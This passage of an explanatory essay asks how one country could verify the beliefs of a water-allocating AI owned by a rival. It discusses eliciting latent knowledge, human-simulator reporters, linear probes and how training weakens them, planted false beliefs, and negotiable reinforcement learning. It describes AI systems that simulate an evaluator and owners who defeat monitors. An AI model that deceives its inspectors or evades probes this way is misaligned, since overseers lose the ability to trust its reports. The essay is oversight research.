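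The number of situations to test grows quickly as the AI uses more inputs. Suppose it uses 20 levels each of reservoir height, snowpack and soil moisture, ten forecasts and the month of the year. That makes 960,000 situations, which B could test in 11 days at one a second. If the AI also uses the previous month's readings and forecast, there are nearly 77 billion, and testing them all would take about 2,400 years.

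B would have to test a sample instead. If the AI makes no bad decisions in 3,000 randomly chosen situations, B can be 95% confident that it goes wrong in fewer than one in 1,000. An AI that goes wrong in one in 10,000 would pass that test about 74% of the time, and A could choose the most important drought as the situation where it fails.

Random tests also cover only the conditions someone thought to simulate. The limits that Bellot and colleagues proved for new environments apply here too, so no number of tests under the old conditions can guarantee a correct prediction of what the AI will do after a new dam is built or the climate changes.

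### Auditing a separate world model

Another option is to build the system with its world model as a separate component that both countries can read. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining such a model with a formal statement of what counts as safe and a verifier that proves the AI meets it. The proof applies only to the world as the model describes it.

Suppose the two countries agree on the table of payoffs and the 0.3, and install a checker that blocks any allocation worth less than 90% of the best one. The checker would reject a shipment to A, which is worth 58% of the best, and allow a shipment to B or a split. It would reject the shipment to A whether the AI proposed it because of a false forecast, a short list of options or a rigged tie-break, so B would no longer need to know what the AI privately believes or how it plans.

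Someone still has to write the model of the environment, and Richens and colleagues note that AI systems may learn to act in complex environments faster than people can model them. They suggest extracting the model from a capable agent. That could work for a developer checking its own system. But if A and B are rivals, the agent belongs to A, so the model B uses for its checks could contain anything A had planted in the agent.

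Lu and colleagues offer a more limited guarantee, covering only the transitions an inspector can check in a trusted test environment. They tried it in a maze with 625 positions. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent collected the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. It often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent planned honestly from a learned world model, so the experiment shows how gaps in that model affect behavior, but not what a planner designed to exploit them would do.

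Even a perfect proof covers only the agreed model. B could prove that splitting the reserve supplies 70,000 people in every state in the table. But if the pipeline to B has a crack that neither country included in the model, the water won't arrive even though the proof is valid.

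## Can beliefs be read out of a neural network, and can the reading be trusted?

An AI that answers test questions using one forecast and allocates water using another can fool an inspector who infers its beliefs from its choices. Looking inside the network might expose the second forecast, but only if the network contains beliefs and B has a reliable way to find them.

### Is there a belief to read?

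Philosophers disagree about what it means to say that an agent gives a drought in A a probability of 0.3. Constructivists hold that the 0.3 is part of a convenient summary of the agent's preferences. Realists hold that it describes an internal state, separate from the preferences, that helps cause them. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott defends a form of realism and asks when two descriptions of an agent are equivalent.

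Under the exchange rule, an AI that wrongly assigns a probability of 0.7 to the drought striking A makes the same choices as one that has the true odds but counts people 5.4 times as heavily when the drought strikes A as when it strikes B. A constructivist regards these as two descriptions of one agent, while Elliott regards them as two different agents. For Elliott, two descriptions differ only in notation if one rule converts all the probabilities and another converts all the scores. No single rule converts the scores here, because supplying 100,000 people scores 100 in either drought under the declared objective, but about 233 in A's drought and 43 in B's under the weighted version.

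If the constructivists are right, a complete record of the AI's choices would contain everything there is to know about its beliefs, so B would have nothing to look for inside the network. But then it would also make little sense to confirm the objective separately. B's inspector is already making a claim about an internal state when he or she says that the system contains a plain head count and not a weighted one. An inspector who accepts that claim has little reason to reject realism about beliefs.

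Realism makes it possible to read a belief correctly or incorrectly. Elliott points out that the same belief can be stored as very different numbers. For example, a system could store ten to the power of each probability, and multiply where the textbook formula adds, without changing how it reaches its choices. It would then store the true 0.3 as about 2 and the false 0.7 as about 5. B can't tell what a stored number means without knowing how the rest of the system uses it.

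Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs, because they are trained only to predict the next word. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) replies that a process's goal does not determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet they came to track the truth about many things. The paper leaves open whether language models do the same, and proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief.

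| Condition | What it requires | Example at the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the system should know the answer | Settled facts about pipes and rivers read as true |
| Coherence | Readings obey logic and probability, whatever the wording | 0.3 for a drought in A goes with 0.7 for a drought in B |
| Uniformity | One method of reading works across subjects | The method works for dams as well as for weather |
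| Use | The system relies on the state when it decides what to do | Changing the state changes the allocation |

Country A could satisfy the first three conditions and still deceive B. Accuracy tests need questions with settled answers, so they would not include the odds of the next drought, and one planted error would barely affect the score. Herrmann and Levinstein note that whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could trick it into having terrible beliefs. Coherence is a weak test by itself, since "most Westerners believe this" is also a fairly coherent property of sentences. An AI might also hold two forecasts, an accurate and coherent one that has no effect on what it does with the water, and another that it acts on. Only the condition of use distinguishes them.

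### Asking the system what it believes

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why the obvious approach of training a system to answer questions about what it knows may fail. Its example is an imagined AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video, the AI has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. So its developers add a *reporter*, a second output trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

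The developers can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and in those situations two kinds of reporter do equally well. A *direct translator* converts the AI's own picture of events into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two disagree only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when the developers need the truth. If the developers get any training answers wrong, the simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes.

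*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes several remedies that Christiano and colleagues considered. A skilled operator could stage and correctly label thefts that fool ordinary observers, but she could not stage tricks that no human would think of. Developers could also penalize complicated reporters, because the AI has already worked out where the diamond is, and translating its conclusion ought to be simpler than simulating a human mind. But translation might be the more complicated job if the AI keeps track of individual atoms. None of the dozen or so strategies they discussed fully satisfied them.

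### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use *causal influence diagrams*, whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The variables include facts about the world, the AI's answer and its reward. An arrow from a fact to the answer means that the AI sees that fact before it answers. One diagram describes the world as it is, and a second describes the world as the AI believes it to be. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if the AI considers it the most probable one.

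Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers see the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about temperature. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun shone, though the AI may be able to infer this from the other readings.

An AI is *robustly capable* if it adopts the policy with the highest expected reward however the probabilities in its environment change. Suppose an AI's reward depends on the real wind, measured at another station, and the AI learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. A robustly capable AI stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from its prior and the other measurements.

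Friedl and colleagues then add an evaluator, who rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. They first show that if the evaluator's mistakes during training are predictable, every robustly capable AI learns to repeat them in almost all the environments they consider, even where it believes something else.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. If the training procedure does not favor some AIs over others when all are robustly capable under the training conditions, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of one that answers honestly.

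The proof compares a reward function that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards agreeing with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, the same policies maximise both. An AI that always seeks agreement therefore performs perfectly in training, and the procedure provides no basis for rejecting it. When conditions change and the evaluator is wrong, this AI gives the wrong answer too.

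To extend the weather example, suppose the evaluator assumes that every dry day is sunny, and this is true throughout training. An AI that reports whether it is sunny and an AI that reports what the evaluator would assume both get full marks. Their reports first differ on a dry but overcast day.

The theorem shows that training cannot guarantee honesty when feedback depends only on behavior, but it doesn't estimate how often such training would fail. Two AIs that give identical answers may differ inside, so feedback based on their internal states could favor the honest one. Friedl and colleagues suggest such feedback as future work. They assume that the AI and its questioners describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice.

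Even a guarantee of honesty, as they define it, would not be enough for B. If B asks where the next drought will strike, an honest AI answers "B" whether it puts the chance of a drought in A at 0.3 or at 0.48. But it sends the whole reserve to B at 0.3 and splits the reserve at 0.48. B would do better to ask how many of the next ten droughts will strike A. If the AI treats the droughts as independent, the number it considers most likely is three at 0.3 and five at 0.48.

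### Reading the network with a probe

The usual tool for reading internal states is the probe, which Slocum and colleagues used on planted beliefs. The most common kind is the *linear probe*. As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The inspector records the activations for many sentences already known to be true or false. A program then looks for weights that make the following sum high for the true sentences and low for the false ones:

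score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. The inspector can then run a new sentence through the network and calculate its score. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence.

Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards gets 0.

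Probes are very accurate on the kind of data used to fit them, but much less reliable on other data. An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell was highly accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

A probe's reliability can depend on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes fitted to simple facts were nearly perfect on those facts from the fourth layer onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked the negated versions almost exactly backwards, and they handled both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. Someone who tested the probes only on simple facts would have had no reason to avoid the early layers.

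*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Each scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes fitted to any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. But a probe fitted to one kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on those five types. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly prioritizes how well probes work on unfamiliar data. That is the right standard for B, whose purpose is to read a belief that nobody has labeled.

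*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports more mixed results. Its probes for medical questions mostly held up when the style of language changed, but not when statements were negated or came from a different collection of texts. The paper also cites a method that reduced the calibration error of probes by up to 96% on one set of medical questions. A probe is *calibrated* if, for example, three in ten of the statements it scores at 0.3 are true. AUROC does not measure calibration. A probe that scored every true statement at 0.9 and every false one at 0.8 would have a perfect AUROC, but it would be poorly calibrated because none of the statements it scored at 0.8 would be true.

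B needs a well-calibrated probe because a belief of 0.3 and a belief of 0.38 lead to different allocations. Probes are usually calibrated against the facts, which shows how often their readings are true, but B needs to know how strongly the AI believes something, whether or not it is true. When the AI believes a planted falsehood, the probe should read it as true, as Slocum and colleagues' probes usually did. To calibrate the probe for belief, B needs examples where it already knows how strongly the AI believes a claim. B could state the odds of invented events in the prompt and fit the probe to those odds, but the probe might then learn only to find the number in the prompt.

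### What is the probe measuring?

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily an inspector can misinterpret a probe. A model learned a game in which it should tell an ally a secret from its prompt, either 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards, lied to the rival in every test. A probe fitted to its conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on its conversations with the rival. An inspector could misread that score as evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

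But the true answer and the expected answer are always the same in conversations with the ally, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu fitted a second probe to both kinds of conversation, where the two answers sometimes differ. It scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they did contain the true answer. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the second probe also had about twice as many examples. The secret was stated in the prompt, so the probe may only have read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu does not claim that the model believed or used the information.

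Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not apply to probes, but a similar ambiguity arises with them. In the theorem's training environment, the truth always matches the evaluator's judgment, and in the conversations with the ally, the truth always matches the expected answer. Looking inside the network does not remove the ambiguity if the inspector's examples contain it. An inspector can fix this by adding examples where the truth and the other answer differ, but only on subjects where the inspector knows the truth.

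To find out whether a system uses what a probe has found, researchers alter the activations and watch the output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends an umbrella when asked what to bring on a rainy day. If researchers shift its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that belief.

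At the reservoir, such a test could also calibrate the probe. Suppose B has verified the payoffs and the planner is honest. B gradually raises the state it takes to be the AI's estimate of drought in A. If B has found the right state, the AI should change its allocation at 0.375 and again at 0.625, which marks two points on the probe's scale. If the unaltered reading lies below the first mark, the AI's estimate is below 0.375. This would work only if the AI handled altered activations as it handles natural ones.

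### When the owner trained the system

Most research on probes assumes that the inspector and the developer are on the same side. Here A trained the network and decides what B may see. If A allows only questions and answers, B can observe only the AI's behavior, and A can train the AI to say whatever B's hydrologists would expect. Friedl and colleagues consider developers who want an honest AI and may fail to get one, but A may want the simulator.

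Access to the activations helps, but training can make a probe unreliable. Jayabahu cites a study of four models in which probes averaged only 0.376 on unfamiliar data after further training, even though nobody had trained the models to defeat them. An owner who tried to defeat the probes might make them even less accurate. In another study that Jayabahu cites, monitors that read one token at a time were highly vulnerable to an adversary, but two other designs remained robust. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the representations of flattering lies and other falsehoods are less alike in models trained for chat than in the original models, so a probe fitted before chat training may not work afterwards.

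B's best reply is to control the test. It could insist on access to the deployed version's activations and use a secure enclave to confirm that the weights match. It could then fit its own probes to examples A has never seen, including cases where the true answer and the expected answer differ.

B should also keep each probe unchanged when making comparisons. Jayabahu gave one model 14 different sets of instructions without changing its weights. Fitting a new probe for each set produced scores from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. An inspector who refitted the probe each time might have accused the owner of hiding something, even though the network still represented the truth in much the same way.

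These precautions don't solve the problem of finding suitable examples. B can instruct the AI to lie about something B already knows, but a lie told on instruction may look different inside the network from a lie that A has trained into it. And an AI that repeats a planted false belief isn't lying, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag it.

### Which beliefs can change the decision?

A large model holds far more beliefs than B could check, but few of them affect the water. B can find the important ones with a *sensitivity analysis*, which changes one figure at a time and notes when the best action changes. The table shows this analysis for an AI with the verified objective and an honest planner. Supplies are in thousands of people.

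| Belief | Correct figure | Choice changes when the figure is | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the drought strikes A | 0.3 | Above 0.375 | Split |
| Supply from a shipment to B in B's drought | 100 | Below 91.4 | Split |
| Supply from a split in B's drought | 70 | Above 78.6 | Split |
| Supply from a shipment to A in A's drought | 100 | Above 206.7 | Send to A |
| Supply from a shipment to B in A's drought | 20 | Never | None |
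| Chance that the gate on B's side fails, cutting off 500,000 people | 0 | Above 5.6% | Send to A |

B should check the gate most carefully, because a small error there makes the AI send the whole reserve to A. A 9% error in the second figure is enough to make the AI split the reserve, while the fourth figure would have to more than double to change its decision. B can ignore the fifth figure, because even if that shipment supplied nobody, sending the water to B would still tie with splitting it.

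Checking figures one at a time misses errors that matter only in combination. The AI still sends the water to B if it puts the chance of drought in A at 0.34, or if it thinks a shipment to B would supply 95,000 people in a drought there instead of 100,000. If it makes both errors, it values the shipment at 69.5 and splits the reserve. A thousand figures form 499,500 pairs to check, as well as larger combinations, but first discarding the figures that barely affect any option's value can eliminate most of these checks.

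A more serious weakness is that B can only test beliefs it has thought of. The gate is in the table because B suspected it. B could look for unsuspected beliefs by tracing the decision back through the network. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes inference-time intervention, which fits a probe to each of the network's attention heads, the components that move information between words. The method then alters the activations of the heads whose probes are most accurate. B could instead alter each component in turn, record which ones change the allocation, and try to work out what those represent. A false belief about the gate might then show up as a component that affects the allocation but has nothing to do with drought.

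This is a proposal with no established procedure. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that researchers had no comprehensive tests of use, because nobody understood the overall algorithm a language model uses to turn its beliefs into output. A component that affects the allocation might also belong to the planner. Altering that component would show B where to look, but not whether B had found a false belief or a rigged shortlist.

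### When the AI knows more than the inspector

Suppose A's AI has analyzed seismic data that B lacks, and it estimates a 2% chance of an earthquake each year. B doesn't know the correct answer, so it can't check a probe's reading of that estimate against it. B could fit a probe to easier questions and hope it works on this one too, but the probe could fail like Christiano and colleagues' reporter, which answers easy questions correctly and hard ones incorrectly.

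*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) mentions two other ways to evaluate a system that knows more than its judges. People can grade its answers with the help of AI assistants, which were trained on feedback from people who also had assistants. Or two AIs can debate in front of a human judge. B could have its own AI argue against its rival A's, but that would help only if B's AI understood earthquakes about as well as A's did and had access to the same data. Otherwise the better-informed AI might simply make the better argument.

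We can check whether an AI's beliefs are coherent without knowing the true answers. For example, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody knows the number of stars in the Milky Way, but everybody knows it is either even or odd. If the AI believes the chance of an earthquake is 2% each year and treats the years as independent, it should put the chance of at least one in fifty years at about 64%. If B reads 5% instead, which fits an annual chance of one in 1,000, then at least one of the readings is wrong or the AI's beliefs are inconsistent. As with the skewed drought forecast, this check would catch an owner who had altered a single figure, but not an owner who had made all the related figures agree.

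B can also test whether the AI acts on the 2% estimate, without knowing anything about earthquakes or whether the estimate is right. B could lower the internal reading step by step and see whether the AI starts sending water to B. If it does, B has found a belief that is keeping the water in A.

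## How could an inspector tell a planted error from an honest disagreement?

Suppose B has correctly read the beliefs of A's AI. The AI puts the chance of a drought in A at 0.7 and acts on that figure, while B's hydrologists put it at 0.3. B accuses A of planting the error, and A's officials reply that their forecasters disagree with B's about the climate. B cannot settle this by looking further inside the network, because the same 0.7 could be there whether A's engineers were trying to forecast accurately or to get more water for A.

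### False, miscalibrated and insincere beliefs

Here, a belief is *false* if its probability is far from the real one. A forecaster is *miscalibrated* if its probabilities don't match how often the events happen. Showing this takes many forecasts, and good calibration doesn't make a forecaster useful. If an event happens in about 30% of years, an AI that said 0.3 every year would be well calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't identify the years when the event was more likely.

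A belief is *insincere* if whoever puts it forward does not hold it. The AI acts on the 0.7, so if anyone is insincere, it is the officials who chose its prior. An insincere belief can still be accurate, as it would be if A's officials privately expected 0.5 but set the AI to 0.3 to please B. If the officials sincerely hold a false belief, B loses as much water as it would if they had planted it.

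Honest parties can disagree even when they have seen the same data. Suppose each country's hydrologists start with a prior equivalent to ten years of data. The prior held by A's team counts seven droughts in A, and the one held by B's team counts three. Both teams then observe ten years with four droughts in A. A's team now estimates the yearly chance of drought in A at 11/20, or 0.55, and B's team estimates it at 7/20, or 0.35. Both have updated correctly, but an AI with the first estimate splits the reserve and one with the second sends it to B. A may also have data that B lacks, such as snow measurements from a military zone.

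The best clues to insincerity are outside the AI. A's farm ministry gains from importing grain whenever the chance of a drought in A is above 0.4. If the AI puts the chance above that and the ministry never imports any, A's government may not believe its own AI. The direction of the errors is another clue. Suppose B disputes 20 of the AI's figures and 16 of them favor A. If each error were equally likely to help either side, 16 or more would favor A only about 0.6% of the time. But honest errors often have a common source, and one outdated rainfall map could account for all 16.

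### A central bank with a private forecast

Economists have studied a similar dispute in monetary policy. *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri, 1984) describes a central bank that lets the money supply grow faster than planned. The bank claims that people want to hold more money and that it is supplying the extra to keep prices stable. Its critics claim that it is creating inflation to expand employment. Nobody outside the bank can check which claim is true, because the bank's forecast of money demand is private.

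The bank has a motive to mislead the public even if it wants what the public wants. Firms and workers agree on wages before the bank acts, based on the inflation they expect. The bank is then tempted to reduce unemployment by creating more inflation than they expected. People come to expect this and set higher wages in advance, so the country ends up with more inflation but no more jobs. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, because the best policy to promise is no longer the best policy once people have relied on the promise.

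Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, give a simple example. Unemployment is U + x − μ, where U is its natural rate, x is the growth in wages and μ is inflation. Social welfare is

−½ × [(U + x − μ)² + (μ − θ)²]

Everyone knows this formula, but only the bank sees θ, a random shock that averages zero and determines how much inflation is currently desirable. The table shows inflation under three arrangements and the average welfare loss, calculated from the formula.

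| Arrangement | Inflation | Average loss compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: the bank commits to responding honestly to θ | θ/2 | 0 |
| Fixed target | 0 | One quarter of the variance of θ |
| Full discretion | U + θ/2 | U²/2 |

A fixed inflation target keeps the bank from using its information, while discretion lets it give in to the temptation to inflate. Canzoneri discussed such a target and conjectured that the best arrangement would be complicated because it would have to take account of the bank's past claims. Athey and colleagues found that, for a broad class of economies, the best arrangement is just a legal cap on inflation. The bank does as it likes below the cap, and nobody has to judge whether its forecast is sincere. However, the bank can't respond fully when the economy needs more inflation than the cap allows. The stronger the temptation, the lower the best cap,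 until the bank has no discretion left.

Athey and colleagues also cite Walsh's 1995 result that the right contract removes the problem entirely if central bankers care about their own pay. They add that such contracts are difficult or impossible to implement for many reasons, and are rare at best.

McCallum (1984), in *Credibility and Monetary Policy*, accepted that the public cannot tell from a single period whether a central bank is following its rule or exploiting people's expectations. But he pointed out that observations over several periods can reveal the difference, because average money growth will be higher if the bank is cheating. In the table, inflation averages U under full discretion and zero under the other two arrangements.

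Economists have found it harder to establish whether central banks have private information at all. Romer and Romer called it "often posited, but rarely tested" in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*. Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2022) report in *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage* that earlier studies found the Federal Reserve forecast inflation better than the private sector. But Bauer and Swanson (2023) argue in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* that some of the evidence for private information could equally mean that the Fed and private forecasters were responding to the same public news. If economists still disagree about this, B is unlikely to prove that A has no secret data behind its 0.7.

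The analogy with central banking fails in several ways, most of which make B's position worse. The bank in these models serves the same public that distrusts it, whereas A's officials may want B to go short. The public also knows how often each value of θ occurs, so it would notice if the bank misreported by announcing a high value every year, but A and B disagree about those frequencies. A legislature can impose a cap on its own central bank, but no legislature has authority over both countries. B's one advantage is that we have assumed it can read the forecast.

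### Scoring forecasts against a shared record

B can also compare the forecasts with events, without judging A's motives. Each year, both countries record their odds in advance. Each forecast then scores the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, in units called *nats*. This is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters who want the best average score should state the probability they really believe. The rule won't make A sincere if A cares more about the water than its score, but the scores show whose forecasts are better.

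If the true chance of a drought in A is 0.3, each drought in B adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats, to the honest forecast's lead over the 0.7 forecast, and each drought in A subtracts the same amount. On average, the lead grows by 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.34 nats a year. At that rate, it takes about nine years to reach 3 nats, which means the record is about 20 times as likely under the honest forecast as under the 0.7 forecast.

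Luck matters too, because the odds pass 20 to 1 only once B has had four more droughts than A, which takes ten years on average. If the 0.7 were right, the record would have only about a 3% chance of ever reaching that point.

| Belief in dispute | A's figure | True figure | Nats per year | Years to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought in A, high enough to send the water to A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 9 |
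| Drought in A, just high enough to split the reserve | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.014 | 213 |
| A release bursts the dam, cutting off 500,000 people | 11.5% | 0.1% | 0.12 | 25 |
| A release bursts the dam, cutting off 5 million people | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.012 | 248 |
| Either claim about the dam, if the AI withholds the water | Any | 0.1% | 0 | Never |

The drought rows give averages, and the two rows about releases assume that the AI releases water every year and the dam holds. Each safe release multiplies the odds against the 11.5% figure by only 1.13. A single burst would multiply the odds in A's favor by 115, undoing 39 years without one. But an AI that believes the 11.5% figure keeps the water behind the dam, and both forecasts predict that nothing will happen there.

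If an AI learns, its forecasts also give B less evidence of its original error. Suppose A's AI starts with the Beta(7, 3) prior, an honest AI starts with the opposite prior, Beta(3, 7), and drought strikes A in exactly 30% of years. Both AIs update their forecasts every year, so the forecasts grow more alike. The odds against A's AI take about 76 years to reach 20 to 1 and never exceed 30 to 1. B should therefore also score A's opening forecast of 0.7 as though it had never changed.

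A very bad score shows that A's forecast was bad, not that A was dishonest. But it gives B a reason to ask for an explanation, because an honest forecaster should revise a forecast that has scored so badly. B could also ask A at the start what record of outcomes would change its mind. If that record then appears and A still defends the 0.7, B has stronger evidence of bad faith than the original disagreement provided.

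### An AI that serves both countries

The score could also decide how much influence each country has over the AI. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, possibly rival nations, that have different beliefs and utility functions and might build a machine together instead of racing to build their own. Critch looks for *Pareto optimal* policies, which can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off, when each party judges by its own beliefs.

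John Harsanyi showed that if the parties share beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. Critch shows that fixed weights are not enough when beliefs differ. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each expects 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The second policy is a bet on the color, and no robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected value that high.

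Critch's theorem says that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, it follows two rules. The machine judges each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and it updates the weights as follows:

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability that the party's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the machine rescales the weights to add up to one. The formula looks like Bayes' rule because the proof uses an imaginary, hidden coin toss. On one result, the world works as Alice believes and her utility is the right one to maximise; on the other, the same is true of Bob's beliefs and utility. As the machine's observations favour one party's beliefs, it gives more weight to that party's utility.

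Suppose A and B own the reservoir's AI together. Both give it the head count as its objective, but A gives it a forecast of 0.7 and B gives it a forecast of 0.3. The two forecasts start with equal weights. Because the objective is the same, the AI acts on their weighted average.

| Record so far | A's weight | Chance of drought in A that the AI acts on | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more droughts in A than in B | 0.84 | 0.64 | Send to A |
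| Equal numbers, or no record | 0.50 | 0.50 | Split |
| One more drought in B than in A | 0.30 | 0.42 | Split |
| Two more droughts in B than in A | 0.16 | 0.36 | Send to B |
| Four more droughts in B than in A | 0.03 | 0.31 | Send to B |

If the true chance is 0.3, B waits five years on average before its first full shipment. B would have received the full shipment from the first year if both sides had forecast honestly.

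### Does this remove the gain from a skewed prior?

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) developed the theory further. One of its peer reviewers (NIPS, 2018) thought the rule would stop people from submitting models they don't believe, because each party gains from a model that predicts well. Another objected that the parties may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely. Critch had assumed that each party knows what the other believes, and he listed honest reporting as an open problem.

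The cake example shows that Alice can gain by lying. Suppose the starting weights are equal, and Alice is 90% sure of red but tells the robot 50%. If the cake looks red, her 50% still outweighs Bob's 10% by enough that the robot gives her all of it. If it looks green, Bob's 90% no longer outweighs her 50% by enough for him to get it all, so the robot halves it. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, which is less than he would get if the robot always halved the cake.

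A country can also gain by exaggerating if it wants the water soon. If A claims a chance of 0.96, the AI acts on 0.63 in the first year and sends all the water to A. If the drought then strikes B, A's weight falls to about 5% and the AI starts sending the water to B, but A has already had a year's water.

The rule has no effect on claims that are never tested. Suppose B says the chance that a release bursts the dam is 0.1% and A says 23%. An AI that plans one year at a time acts on the average, about 11.6%, and withholds the water. Both countries predicted that the dam would hold if nobody released any water, so their weights stay equal.

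A party that loses influence may also abandon the agreement. If A owned the dam, for example, it could close the gates as soon as its weight fell. Desai and colleagues built an agent for two principals (the parties it serves) and put it on a grid representing a frozen lake. The first principal believed that every move would work and wanted the agent to reach one goal. The second believed that moves would fail 20% of the time and wanted it to reach another. When no moves failed, the agent headed for the second principal's goal at first, then turned toward the first principal's goal after eight successful moves. By the second principal's estimate, its expected reward then dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues note that parties in this position may be tempted to end cooperation. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, likewise say that making the bets explicit could help negotiations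 if the parties remain willing to honor the contract once the bets are settled.

Critch suggests that the weights could also be used in a trade, with one party giving up some of its weight in exchange for the other's private information. B could offer A more influence in return for A's snow measurements, which B's hydrologists could then check.

### Rules that work whoever is sincere

B could instead ask for a rule that protects it whatever A's motives are. The two countries could agree on the probabilities for certain questions and require the AI to use them, as the audited world model does for a whole environment. Or they could limit the AI's actions regardless of its beliefs, as the cap on inflation does. For example, the AI might have to either send the reserve to B or split it. The table compares these options by the average number of people supplied, in thousands.

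| Rule | Honest AI that knows where each drought will strike | Honest AI that knows the chance of drought in A has risen to 0.7 | AI with the worst planted belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 76 | 10 |
| The AI must use the agreed payoffs and a chance of 0.3 | 76 | 44 | 76 |
| The AI must send to B or split | 91 | 70 | 70 |

Agreed probabilities give the most protection against a planted belief, but they discard whatever A really knows and become harmful if the climate changes. The countries could reduce these problems by updating the 0.3 each year from gauges they both read, but they would still have to anticipate every question.

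The limit on actions protects B a little less, but it keeps more of the benefit of A's knowledge and requires no agreement about the weather. But if the dam really is weak, a ban on withholding water could force the AI to burst it. An exception for emergencies would solve that problem only if A could not invoke it whenever it liked. Athey and colleagues note that the inflation cap would in general vary with conditions everyone can observe, and the exception could work the same way. For example, the AI could be allowed to withhold water only when strain gauges installed by both countries passed an agreed reading.

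Neither rule shows whether an untested belief is true. To find out, B could demand *forced trials*, in which the AI has to try an option it would otherwise avoid. If A says that a release has an 11.5% chance of bursting the dam, then by A's own figures a release supplies only about 240 fewer people on average than withholding the water. That difference gives A little reason to refuse a single trial, although A could reasonably care about more than the average.

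However, one safe release would prove very little, and it would take about 25 to reach odds of 20 to 1 against A's claim. If A were telling the truth, there would be a 95% chance of the dam bursting during those trials. Smaller releases would be safer, but A could say they don't show how the dam would behave at full flow. And if engineers ran the trial, the result would not refute a dogmatic prior, which predicts disaster only if the AI itself deviates.
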